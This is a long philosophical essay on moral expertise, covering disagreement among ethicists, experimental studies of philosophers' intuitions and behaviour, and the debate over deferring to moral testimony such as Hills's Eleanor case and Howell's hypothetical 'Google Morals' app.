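1. Other people deny our controversial moral beliefs, and we have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that we are.
2. If someone denies a belief of ours, and we have no more reason to think that person mistaken than ourselves, the belief is not knowledge.
3. So our controversial moral beliefs are not knowledge.

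McGrath didn't want her argument from disagreement to undermine scientific knowledge as well. If nearly everyone agrees with you, or if the experts do, you have a reason to think that the dissenter is wrong. We can therefore still know that humans evolved from other species, even though some people deny it, because biologists agree about it. Beliefs about abortion don't have this support, since McGrath thought that we can't identify the moral experts without an independent check, which we lack.

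Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that the argument would still rule out too much of what we know. Some pastors say that the earth is less than 10,000 years old and that God planted the fossils to make it look older. They don't accept fossils as a check on who the experts are, so by McGrath's standard we wouldn't know that the earth is millions of years old. Cosker-Rowland replies that when two theories explain the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one that involves fewer kinds of things, and that believers in a young earth generally accept this rule too. The rule favors the biologists' theory, which doesn't need anyone to have planted the fossils.

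Decker and Groll also used the example of Marilyn vos Savant, who answered a puzzle in her magazine column in 1990. A game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch. Vos Savant correctly said that switching improves the chance of winning. Professors of mathematics wrote to tell her she was wrong, and the controversy died down only after about a thousand experiments in schools supported her. She surely knew the answer even while the professors disagreed with her.

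Cosker-Rowland deals with such cases by allowing people to keep their knowledge in some further circumstances, such as when their opponents have not answered their arguments. This is reasonable, but it is little help to someone with a view about abortion, because each side has been answering the other for decades and neither can run an experiment to settle the dispute.

Other critics attacked the first premise. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argued that it was poorly supported and probably false. Sherman recounts that McGrath responded by accepting that opponents of slavery had good reason to think they were better placed to judge than its defenders, whose financial interests were likely to distort their judgement. But she asked whether anyone could point to a present-day controversy in which one side is so clearly at a disadvantage.

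Sherman tentatively offers two cases in which one side can claim to be better placed to judge: the disagreements over same-sex marriage and the equality of women. He thinks you can claim this if you have an advantage that meets three conditions: most people with an opinion on the matter agree that it is an advantage, your opponents would probably have to admit this if they thought about it, and you can explain why they haven't noticed that they lack it. One example is being willing to consider that you might be wrong, because people who refuse to do so will never correct their mistakes. He doesn't count having heard moving sermons in favour of same-sex marriage, because his opponents would call them indoctrination and he himself doesn't think such sermons make anyone a more credible judge.

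Sherman's test is good because people can apply it without first agreeing about the moral question. But it is hard to use, because each side tends to think the other is dogmatic, and Sherman has to rely partly on his own impression that most open-minded people agree with him. The test also can't settle disputes like the one over eating meat, where many informed and open-minded people disagree.

He also noticed that McGrath had given two different accounts of how many dissenters it takes to undermine a belief. In 2008 she allowed that the distribution of opinion can itself be a reason to suspect the dissenter. In 2011 she wrote that one dissenter is enough, if you have no more reason to think that person is mistaken than to think you are. The 2008 view seems better. If ten friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill and nine get the same figure, the tenth has probably made a mistake.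 On this view, a philosopher who opposes capital punishment has less reason to doubt that belief than one who is sure that consequentialism is true, because more philosophers agree with the first.

### Authorities and advisers

Disagreement in a field might mean that it has no experts, or that it has experts but outsiders can't tell who they are. Lackey separates these two worries in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*.

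She has two answers to the first worry. First, specialists who disagree about whether abortion is wrong mostly agree about which issues bear on it, such as whether a fetus is a person, so they could be experts on the state of the argument. This is close to Mintz-Woo's weak expertise. Second, one side might be reliably right despite the disagreement, just as a very modest doctor may be right nearly every time even though she doubts her diagnoses too much to count as knowing them.

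Lackey thinks the second worry is serious only if we treat experts as authorities whose word replaces our own reasons, as Zagzebski recommends. Suppose a woman regards two ethicists as authorities and they contradict each other about whether she should end her father's life support. She can't believe both, and to choose between them she would have to weigh the reasons she was supposed to set aside.

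If she treats them as advisers, she can weigh both opinions, and their disagreement may help her, because she hears the case for each option. She can also, Lackey adds, choose advisers for qualities she can recognise, such as clear explanation, careful listening and an open mind.

Advisers also have to be able to answer questions. Lackey describes a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She hasn't seen any of his test results and is relying only on a colleague's word. She may know the diagnosis is right, but she can't explain it to him. The student who slept through Singer's lecture would be in much the same position if a friend asked him for advice about charity.

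This is sensible advice about how to use an ethicist, but it doesn't solve the problem of disagreement. Lackey accepts that an adviser must be reasonably reliable, but an open mind and a clear manner don't show which ethicist is right. After listening to both, the woman still has to judge for herself.

A layperson often has no evidence of her own about a question in physics. Lackey replies that the layperson may still have strong evidence that the expert is reliable, and can give the expert's word so much weight that she almost always accepts it. That works for physicists, whose successes are easy to see, but laypeople usually have to judge an ethicist's advice by the reasons given for it.

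### Hard questions and a young subject

As Singh observes, it seems reasonable to expect experts to move towards agreement, so moral realists have to explain why moral philosophers haven't. One explanation is that philosophers mostly discuss hard questions. They can't build careers on arguing that slavery is wrong, so people who read philosophy journals will overestimate how much philosophers disagree. The unanimous answers in the smaller survey of ethicists support this explanation. People who read physics journals will likewise overestimate how much physicists disagree.

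But people seek advice about hard questions, and an adviser's reliability on easy questions is weak evidence of how she will do on hard ones. The explanation also doesn't fit moral theory very well. Philosophers disagree more about what makes killing wrong than about whether slavery is wrong, so their disagreement isn't confined to unusual cases.

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, explained the disagreement differently in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that belief in God had long discouraged people from reasoning freely about morals. Very few non-believers had made ethics their life's work, and it was only in about 1960 that many people began to study non-religious ethics systematically. He therefore thought it was too early to tell whether philosophers would come to agree. He later argued that the best versions of Kantian and consequentialist ethics, which most philosophers regard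 as rivals, lead to the same principles.

So far there is little sign that philosophers are converging on a moral theory. Bourget and Chalmers compared answers from similar departments in 2009 and 2020, and the ten largest changes did not include a change in support for any of the three main moral theories. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, virtue ethics gained about four points relative to its rivals and consequentialism lost four. But eleven years is a short time, and the survey suggests that philosophers seldom change their minds about anything.

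Parfit's explanation is plausible but limited, because quantum mechanics is young too. Physicists agreed within a few years on how to calculate with it, because experiments showed that the calculations worked. A century later, they still disagree about what the theory means. Moral philosophers may not come to agree even with more time if they have no comparable way of finding out who is wrong. Even if Parfit's hopes prove justified, the woman deciding about her father's life support can't wait for philosophers to agree.

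## Whether training in philosophy improves moral judgement

Even if moral philosophers can't find out which of them is wrong, their training might make them better judges than other people. To argue that it does, Lohmar imagined an ordinary person who gets time, books and colleagues. Other researchers have tested real philosophers, mostly by examining their intuitions, which are the immediate judgements about cases that philosophers use as evidence for or against a theory.

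In an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, a doctor could save five patients who need transplants by killing a healthy one and giving them the organs. Most people think at once that the doctor shouldn't do it, and many philosophers treat this reaction as a reason to reject simple forms of utilitarianism. If such reactions are unreliable, theories based on them lose support.

### The expertise defence

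Since the 1990s, researchers have found that people's moral intuitions change with things that shouldn't matter, such as which of two examples they read first. Some philosophers gave a reply that became known as the expertise defence: these findings don't threaten philosophy, because the people in the experiments were mostly undergraduates with no training in it. Timothy Williamson, for example, pointed out that nobody expects physicists to stop their research because untrained students are bad at laboratory experiments. He thought the same reasoning applied to philosophers' use of thought experiments.

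In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini distinguishes two ways to support this reply. One is to name an ability that philosophical training develops, such as resistance to bias, and argue that philosophers have it. The other is to point out that philosophers work much as recognised experts in another field do, so trusting only those experts would be arbitrary. Williamson compares philosophy with physics to put the burden of proof on the critics, without specifying what ability philosophers have acquired.

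Jesper Ryberg argued in 2013 that moral philosophy is too unlike mathematics and chess for comparisons between them to work. A beginner who looks at a difficult chess position has at most a vague idea of who is winning, but people who have never studied philosophy have strong and immediate opinions about difficult moral cases. Ryberg inferred that philosophers' intuitions don't come from their special experience. He also pointed out that chess players find out whether a hunch was right by winning or losing, while a philosopher who rejects a theory because it has a repugnant implication never finds out whether this was correct.

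Rini replies that physics would fail the same tests. People who have never studied physics have firm expectations about how objects move, so they find modern physics counter-intuitive, yet physicists are still experts. She also argues that physicists justify observations and principles by how well they fit together. Moral philosophers who follow John Rawls similarly adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree.

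Rini's answer about beginners is convincing, since laypeople can have strong opinions on a subject that experts understand better. Her comparison of how the two fields justify their claims is less convincing. Physicists who disagree about a new theory can usually agree on what an instrument reads, even though they may need some theory to interpret it, whereas philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism often disagree about particular cases too. Rini herself suggests that critics would do better to test philosophers directly than to argue about comparisons.

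### Trolleys in a different order

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, reported a test of this kind. They gave pairs of moral examples to philosophers with graduate degrees, to other academics and to people outside universities. In one pair, which resembled the two trolley questions in Bourget and Chalmers's survey, someone saves five people by diverting the vehicle towards one person (Switch) or by shoving a person into its path (Push). Some participants read Switch first and others read Push first. The table gives the percentage who rated the two acts as equally good or bad.

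| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53 | 68 |
| Academics in other fields | 55 | 71 |
| Philosophers | 54 | 73 |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50 | 75 |

People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly as well. But whether the two acts are equally bad can't depend on which one somebody reads about first. The gap of 19 percentage points suggests that at least 19% of philosophers would have given a different answer if they had read the cases in the other order.

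The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. Among philosophers who read Switch first, 62 per cent accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first. Other people showed no such pattern. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that philosophers were using their training to find principles that fitted the verdicts they had just given.

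The evidence for this kind of expertise is shaky. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, a larger 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, found that the order of the cases made almost no difference, with 59 per cent of philosophers accepting the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading the other case first.

The effect on verdicts about the cases did reappear. This time 497 philosophers, nearly all with PhDs, took part along with 921 academics from other fields. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much. Across both groups, 24 per cent rated Push and Switch equally when Switch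 came first, and 45 per cent when Push came first.

Ethics specialists did no better. Some participants read a version in which the victim falls through a trapdoor instead of being pushed. Across both versions, 26 per cent of ethics professors rated the pair equally when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did so when it came second. This shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, but with only 99 ethics professors the difference may be due to chance.

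The 2015 study also asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would certainly save 200. The other would have a one in four chance of saving everybody and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that under the first programme 600 people would die. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, the wording had a very large effect. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 79 per cent when they read about deaths. The figures for other academics were 43 and 83 per cent. Philosophers who said they were experts on this effect were no less prone to it.

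David Mandel has suggested that such answers might be reasonable. If people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, the safe option does sound better in that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have influenced answers to the second problem people read just as much, but those answers were closer to an even split. They also think experts would have known that the numbers were exact, but admit there may be another way to make sense of the answers.

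### Your own hands, and a shark

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves. They used Bernard Williams's story of a botanist, Jim, who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people. If Jim shoots one of them himself, the captain will free the other nineteen. Some participants read about Jim, while others read the same story with "you" in his place.

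Forty undergraduates and 62 philosophers read a case about whether someone was obliged to shoot, in which that person was either the reader or a man named Jim. Among the undergraduates, 19 per cent of those who read about themselves thought they were obliged to shoot, and 53 per cent of those who read about Jim thought he was. The philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36 per cent saying they were obliged to shoot and 9 per cent saying Jim was. Another 49 philosophers read about diverting a trolley. Of those who read about themselves, 89 per cent thought it permissible, compared with 64 per cent of those who read about a man named John. An earlier study had found the opposite pattern among undergraduates.

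Perhaps the philosophers trusted their own motives more than Jim's. Tobia and colleagues reply that a defender of philosophers' expertise would have to show that philosophers believe their own motives are more trustworthy and that this belief is true. They also accept that their results don't count against the claim that only ethicists are experts, since they surveyed philosophers of all kinds.

These samples were small, and the effect may not exist. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) looked for it in a larger online study of moral philosophers and laypeople and concluded that it was probably absent in both groups.

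They tested four other effects. In one example, Carl sees a shark swimming towards five people. He can attract it by making a loud noise, but it will then kill a fisherman who is in the way. Laypeople were more willing to say that Carl should make the noise when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. The wording had no statistically significant effect on moral philosophers. But a version of the disease problem swayed both groups, and the philosophers' small advantage over all five examples could have been due to chance.

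Horvath and Wiegmann think that moral philosophers have an advantage in some cases, but that nobody can predict which without doing the experiment. Even the shark result is uncertain. In the discussion below their article, Wiegmann said it would not remain significant if they corrected for having tested several effects, though he would bet on it holding up. The two groups' judgements were also close, with a far smaller gap than one would expect between a chess master and a beginner.

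### What an unstable answer shows

It is strange that these experiments changed some philosophers' answers, because someone who has taught the trolley problem for twenty years ought to be able to repeat her usual answer, whatever she has just read. Rini raises this difficulty for the studies from 2012 and 2013 in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. She suggests that the philosophers who changed their answers may not have been paying attention, may never have made up their minds, or may have known that they wavered.

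Rini argues that none of these explanations would do much damage to philosophy, because a philosopher who knows that her opinion wavers won't build a theory on it. Rawls wanted moral theories to start from what he called considered judgements, which people make with confidence and stick to. Philosophers might therefore be better than other people at deciding which intuitions to use, even if their own intuitions are no better.

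The study from 2015 makes this less likely, because 40 per cent of the philosophers said they had already held a stable opinion about the trolley problem, and the order influenced them as much as it influenced the others, though they may have been reluctant to admit to wavering. As a better test, Rini proposes asking the same philosophers the same questions at different times and recording how confident they are. She also notes that only a minority of philosophers seemed to change their answers in the earlier studies. In the disease and nuclear problems, the gap between 32 and 79 per cent implies that nearly half would have changed theirs.

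All these experiments measure whether people's judgements stay the same when something irrelevant changes, not whether the judgements are true. Instability does show that something has gone wrong, since the same person gives incompatible answers to the same question. But consistent answers can also be wrong. Someone who approves of slavery however the question is worded would get a perfect score. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted method for assessing whether moral claims are true, so it is hard to see how an experiment could settle whether training in philosophy improves moral judgement.

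The results also cover only particular puzzles. A philosopher who can't decide whether pushing someone in front of a trolley is worse than switching its track may have no doubts about torture. And a person could be as easily swayed by wording as anyone else but still judge better overall because she knows more. Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022), in *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, distinguish defending philosophers as "immune experts" from defending them as "informed experts". The experiments are mainly evidence against the claim that philosophers are immune to effects such as wording.

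### What philosophy students learn

Comparing philosophers with other people can't show what training did, because people who choose philosophy may have been different from the start. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* (2023) describes a study that followed philosophy and cognitive science undergraduates at the University of Warsaw for three and a half years. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel asked the students for their verdicts on well-known thought experiments.

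The philosophy students changed their minds about some moral examples during and after the year they took an ethics course. One was Thomson's story of a person who wakes up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he keeps using that person's kidneys. But they didn't change their minds about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any pleasant experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. If the course had taught a general skill, it should have affected their judgements more widely. The researchers found no persuasive evidence that anything students learned carried over to cases they hadn't discussed in class. They think most of the changes probably came from students adopting the standard answers they had to know for their courses.

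If so, many of these students resemble the one who slept through Singer's lecture. But they were undergraduates rather than professional philosophers, and the cognitive science students also had to take some philosophy, which may have hidden part of the effect.

The evidence that philosophers are good at reasoning is stronger. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did unusually well on short mathematical puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In another, philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers at evaluating arguments and evidence. These studies don't show whether philosophy taught them the skill or attracted people who already had it. Undergraduates who took 40 hours of logic lectures got no better at one standard reasoning test. Either way, the findings about philosophers support Mintz-Woo's claim that they are weak experts more than any claim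 that they are strong ones.

### How ethics professors behave

Training might also affect how people behave. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared American ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They examined eight years of voting records and found that ethicists voted about as often as other professors, except political scientists, who voted more. When they sent professors emails that appeared to come from students, each group answered roughly 60 per cent of them.

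In a survey of 573 professors, published in 2014, 60 per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other subjects. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, which was not clearly lower than the 45 per cent among professors outside philosophy. Ethicists also had stricter opinions about giving to charity, but there was no clear evidence that they gave more.

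Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. They too found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on most of the issues. Ethicists did, however, disapprove of eating meat more strongly than other professors did, and they reported eating less of it.

Much of this evidence depends on what professors said about themselves, and it can't show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had studied something else. But it makes it hard to argue that studying ethics generally makes people behave much better.

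Ethicists may know more than other people about what is right even if they don't act on it. A professor who thinks it wrong to eat beef may be right and still eat it because she likes it, just as a doctor may smoke despite knowing the harm. Leibowitz's *Moral Deliberation and Ad Hominem Fallacies* describes how students often ask whether Singer himself gives money to famine relief. He gives a significant part of his income, but teachers may be tempted to answer that whether he gives is irrelevant to whether his argument works.

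Leibowitz thinks the students have a point. If Singer gave nothing, they would have some reason to suspect that he didn't believe his own conclusion. A juror who finds out that the defence lawyer thinks her client is guilty has a similar reason to doubt the defence, since the lawyer may know about evidence she hasn't presented. Students might also learn something from Singer's conduct about whether his principle demands too much. But they can examine his premises for themselves.

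Conduct therefore matters more to people who simply take an ethicist's word. Even for them, the American results on meat are weak evidence against the ethicists' opinion. Most of the ethicists surveyed said that eating mammals was bad, although many of them ate meat and had a motive to say it was fine. The more natural conclusion is that some of them found meat hard to give up.

### What training does for physicists

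Before training, physicists' intuitions are often wrong too. Once a coin thrown straight up has left the hand, the only forces on it are gravity and a little air resistance, but many people think that an upward force from the hand keeps acting on it while it rises.

Courses in physics correct such mistakes, but slowly. In 1998 Richard Hake collected results from 62 introductory courses, in which more than 6,500 students had answered questions about motion and force at the beginning and end. Students made on average 23 per cent of the possible improvement in courses that relied on traditional lectures, and 48 per cent in courses with more discussion and immediate feedback. A class that started with an average score of 40 per cent would have finished on about 54 per cent with lectures, or 69 per cent with more discussion and feedback. Hake could measure this because the questions had known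 answers, whereas nobody can mark a philosophy student's verdict on the trolley problem in the same way.

Even professional scientists don't seem to lose their early intuitions altogether. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2012), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations of natural phenomena as true or false. Some explanations falsely appealed to a purpose, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Jarrett (2012), in *The unscientific thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors*, reports that half of the 80 scientists had only about three seconds for each statement. They accepted 29 per cent of the false purpose-based explanations, compared with 15 per cent for those who could take their time. The time limit hardly affected their answers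 to other false statements, so they weren't just making more mistakes of every kind.

The scientists accepted fewer of these explanations than students and members of the public did, but no fewer than academics in the humanities. A long education in any subject may therefore help people resist such explanations, but training in science seems to give no extra help.

Physicists and moral philosophers thus look rather similar when they have to answer quickly, but physicists don't rely on quick answers for their results. A physicist who briefly believes that trees make oxygen for our benefit will still get the same value for the mass of the electron, because she gets it from instruments and calculations that other physicists can check. Williamson's comparison is weakest here, since a physicist's training consists largely of learning methods that make untrained intuition unnecessary.

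Moral philosophers have methods too, and they usually spend months on an article, not 15 seconds. But many of their arguments still depend on somebody's reaction to a case. Singer distrusts many of these reactions, yet his argument about the pond begins with one. Nearly everyone shares that reaction, so his starting point is more secure than that of a philosopher whose theory depends on whether it is worse to push a man than to flip a switch.

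## Whether it is wrong to defer even to a known moral expert

Experiments have not shown whose moral judgement is reliable, and perhaps they can't. But even if a person knew that a moral expert was reliable, it might be wrong, or at least regrettable, to take the expert's word.

Alison Hills, an Oxford philosopher, introduced the usual example of moral deference in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised it raises moral questions. She talks to a friend instead of thinking about them further, and the friend says eating meat is wrong. Eleanor knows her friend is normally reliable and trustworthy, so she believes it.

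Pessimists think there is something wrong with pure moral deference like Eleanor's, while optimists think it is acceptable in principle. Most pessimists accept that Eleanor could gain knowledge from her friend. McShane (2019) argues in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony* that moral testimony can justify a belief in the same way as any other testimony, and that all the major theories of testimony support this view. Pessimists can agree and still object that something else is missing.

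Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as Google Maps gives directions. He thinks there would still be something wrong with relying on it. The unease even seems to remain when people defer to themselves. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it again. If he has also forgotten his moral views and discovers that he used to think abortion wrong, it seems odd for him to readopt that view for that reason, though he needn't think his old self was a worse judge. (The example would be cleaner with a less controversial question than abortion.)

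### What Eleanor doesn't understand

Hills thinks that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is right or wrong and being able to apply the reasons to new cases. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because it makes animals suffer for little benefit. On Hills's account, if Eleanor understood this, she could normally do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
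2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from the facts about suffering that eating meat is wrong;
4. draw a similar conclusion from similar facts, for example about hens in cages;
5. pick out suffering as the reason, if she knows only that eating meat is wrong;
6. give the right reason in a similar case, if she knows only that the practice is wrong.

She gains none of these abilities by taking her friend's word. If someone offers her an egg or a lab-grown steak, she will have to ask again. Hills compares understanding to practical skills such as swimming, which people learn through practice and not just from explanations.

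According to Hills, understanding also matters because an action deserves full moral credit only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives it only because someone told him it was right. He means well, but he isn't responding to what makes it right, for instance that the customers are entitled to their money.

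Howell doubts the charge that people who defer must act for the wrong reasons. Suppose that Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. The priest is only her source for that fact, just as a label might be her source for the fact that a mushroom is poisonous. This is a good reply to the charge, although Sally still can't say what is wrong with lying.

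Robert Hopkins took a stricter view than Hills. In a passage quoted in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, he wrote that testimony might make moral knowledge available, but "one should not exploit that resource". He thought morality requires people to grasp the grounds of their moral beliefs for themselves. Eleanor might therefore be able to know that eating meat is wrong but not be entitled to use that knowledge. This seems awkward, since when deciding what to eat she would have to ignore her best information until she had worked out the reasons.

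Hills is more lenient. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to do the same. Similarly, a virtuous person would use her own moral understanding, but someone with little of it may do better to ask someone else. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) makes the related point that the value of understanding shows only that deferring is often less than ideal. It doesn't show that Eleanor would do better to disregard a reliable friend, since she wouldn't understand any more if she did.

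Sliwa objects that a friend can pass on reasons too. If Eleanor's friend says that eating meat is wrong because it is cruel, Eleanor can learn both that it is wrong and why. Hills can reply that a person may know a reason without being able to use it, just as someone can memorise the explanation of a chess move and still miss a similar one in the next game. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience.

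Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, raises a different objection to Hills's theory. People often rely on moral intuitions they can't explain. Many are sure that it is worse to push a man off a footbridge than to divert a trolley, though even philosophers have struggled to say why. If Eleanor's lack of understanding were the only problem, relying on one's own unexplained intuitions should seem just as bad. Even if people should trust such intuitions less, as Singer might conclude, most people do trust them, so Hills's theory doesn't fully explain why Eleanor's deference seems odd.

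Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, adds that moral understanding is hard to acquire. If people should think for themselves because they may gain it, they have little reason to do so when they probably won't. Someone who could work out the ethics of eating meat but not the ethics of torture should then be more willing to defer about torture, and people with no training in philosophy should generally defer more than people who have it. Knutzen finds these conclusions dubious, but an optimist could accept them, since we would say the same about medicine.

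### Character and feeling

Howell also doubts that understanding is the only thing missing. He imagines an ethicist called Urkel who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google Morals whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain and whether one should hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, then works out the rest for himself. He can explain and apply his views as well as anyone, but he seems to lack something important.

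Howell thinks deferring may be the right thing to do, but he finds a fault in the person who defers. His view of virtue is roughly Aristotle's. A generous person reliably gives, feels good about giving and believes in giving, and these dispositions reinforce one another. A belief taken from someone else may come without the other dispositions. Eleanor might give up bacon and resent it, or feel nothing when she sees film of a slaughterhouse. She might not notice that her new belief is hard to reconcile with her belief that wearing leather is fine.

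Needing to ask a moral expert may also show that a person already lacked moral concern. If someone has to ask the way from New York to Boston, we conclude only that he doesn't know it, but if he has to ask whether suffering is bad, we suspect that suffering has never bothered him.

Hills replies that other ways of forming moral beliefs carry the same risk. A person can just see that it is right to help the needy without caring very much. She also thinks that trusting a reliable person could be the first step towards the integrated character that Howell describes. Eleanor might stop eating meat because her friend tells her it is wrong, and find a year later that she cares about pigs. This seems right, and it is compatible with Howell's claim that deference doesn't guarantee the right feelings.

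Guy Fletcher connects the problem with desire. We normally expect people who judge something good or right to want it, or at least to care about it, and someone who takes the judgement on trust may do neither. His explanation covers more than morals, since it also seems odd to believe that a film is beautiful, or that a career would suit you, just because someone said so. It is also compatible with moral realism, so it gives realists another answer to McGrath's puzzle. The explanation fits physics too, because we don't expect people who believe the universe is expanding to want it to expand.

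Enoch (2014) is an optimist in *A defense of moral deference*, but he explains the oddness similarly. Moral judgements are often connected with emotions, and we want those emotions to be about the particular things that make an act right or wrong. Eleanor may feel guilty about doing something wrong, but we would like her to feel sorry for the pigs.

Fileva thinks this can't be the whole explanation. A person may feel nothing about a disaster in a distant country and still judge, for good reasons, that it is terrible. We may wish she felt more, but we don't object to how she reached her judgement.

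### A job for everyone

Fileva thinks all these explanations focus too much on the individual. In her view, people in Western societies treat finding out what is right as everybody's job, much as they treat voting. She calls this collective moral governance. Each adult has a duty, and not just a right, to use her own moral judgement, because a community is more likely to find the truth if it consults everyone's arguments and intuitions. Eleanor adds nothing to these if she only repeats what her friend thinks.

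We don't think physicists would learn more about dark matter by asking everybody's opinion, so we leave physics to specialists. It is acceptable to leave a factual question to someone else even out of laziness. For example, nobody minds if you let a friend work out a restaurant tip that you could easily work out yourself.

Unlike the other explanations, Fileva's predicts that moral deference will seem odd in some societies and not in others. She notes that traditional and religious communities often encourage it. But she also thinks there is something undignified about a life of deference. She quotes Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's wisdom for years and laments that he can't even say he made his own mistakes. (Stevens might feel less bitter if his employer had been right.)

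Fileva's argument gives Eleanor a good reason to think about meat at some point, but not a strong reason to ignore her friend tonight. A society can cope with a few people who defer, but it would be in trouble if nearly everyone did because, as Knutzen points out, mistakes spread easily among people who copy one another's conclusions. Fewer people would also be left to notice that the supposed expert was wrong.

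### The risk of wronging someone

Enoch's main argument for deference is that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. He concludes that when taking an expert's word reduces that risk, doing so is sometimes admirable and even morally required.

Suppose Eleanor has a 30 per cent chance of error on each question and her friend has a 10 per cent chance, like the client and the financial adviser in Raz's example. The client risks her own money if she ignores good advice, but ignoring good moral advice often puts someone else's interests at risk. If Eleanor wrongs a colleague by breaking a confidence, wanting to work the question out for herself is a poor excuse when she knew a better judge.

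Knutzen, though a pessimist, finds this argument compelling and accepts that refusing to defer can be reckless. Pessimists can still point to the phrase "other things being equal", because understanding and good character also have value. That value might justify not deferring if the friend were only slightly more reliable or if little were at stake. It is harder to believe that it justifies 20 extra mistakes in every hundred cases when other people suffer the consequences.

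The argument also concerns what people do more than what they believe. Howell distinguishes deferring in action from deferring in belief. A man can wear the shirt his wife recommends without having any opinion about which shirt looks best. Eleanor could likewise stop eating meat because her friend is probably right, yet keep an open mind about whether eating meat is wrong. This would meet Enoch's demand and avoid much of what worries pessimists. But if she knows how reliable her friend is, she has good evidence that eating meat is wrong, and keeping her mind entirely open would be artificial.

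### Ordinary advice

Sliwa thinks the usual examples make moral deference look stranger than it is, and offers the example of Tom and Sara, who are planning a wedding. Sara's family, who are less wealthy than Tom's, have offered a sum that covers less than half the cost. The couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's family for more. They know Tom's parents would be happy to pay, so they don't need anyone to predict the parents' reaction. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust and take the friend's advice.

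There seems to be nothing wrong with the couple deferring to their friend about what is fair. They may defer because they suspect that they are biased, since they will have to pay whatever their parents don't. Most pessimists wouldn't object to this, because the couple's own judgement is impaired and so their deference isn't pure. But the couple may instead defer because they think their friend is simply better at judging what is fair, and this version of the case is a real problem for pessimists.

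Hills answers that taking advice differs from deferring, because someone who takes advice uses it to guide her own thinking and decides on its merits whether to accept it. Sliwa replies that more thinking may be what Tom and Sara should avoid, because it gives them a chance to talk themselves out of an unwelcome answer. People who defer also keep thinking. If a doctor recommended a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, a sensible patient wouldn't swallow it, however reliable the doctor had been before.

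Sliwa then explains why some cases of moral deference do look bad. Sometimes the person deferring is morally ignorant, like the man who has to phone a friend before he rescues a drowning child. Sometimes the person has an ulterior motive. Eleanor might be a self-conscious teenager who wants to fit in with her friends, or she might want someone to blame if she turns out to be wrong. A researcher who has his lab partner interpret all the data, so that the partner will get the blame for mistakes, looks just as bad, though his question isn't a moral one.

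Sliwa thinks the trouble in the original story is that thoughtful people disagree about eating meat. If Eleanor had asked a different friend, she might now believe the opposite. The owner of a painting that might be a Monet would be in the same position if the experts disagreed and he simply believed one of them.

Fileva suspects that this leaves Sliwa with a dilemma. A person who has to ask about an uncontroversial moral question seems ignorant, and she shouldn't trust the answer to a controversial one, so it is unclear when anyone may defer. But the wedding seems to be a good counterexample. Tom and Sara's question isn't so easy that they ought to know the answer, and it isn't a public controversy on which their friend is bound to be unreliable.

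Controversy can't explain any unease that remains when Eleanor knows her friend is reliable about the ethics of eating meat in particular. Howell thinks some unease would remain even if people knew that Google Morals was reliable. He may be right, but nobody has ever had such an app, and people who imagine one may carry over a suspicion that real advisers deserve.

### Advice with reasons, and decisions that people make together

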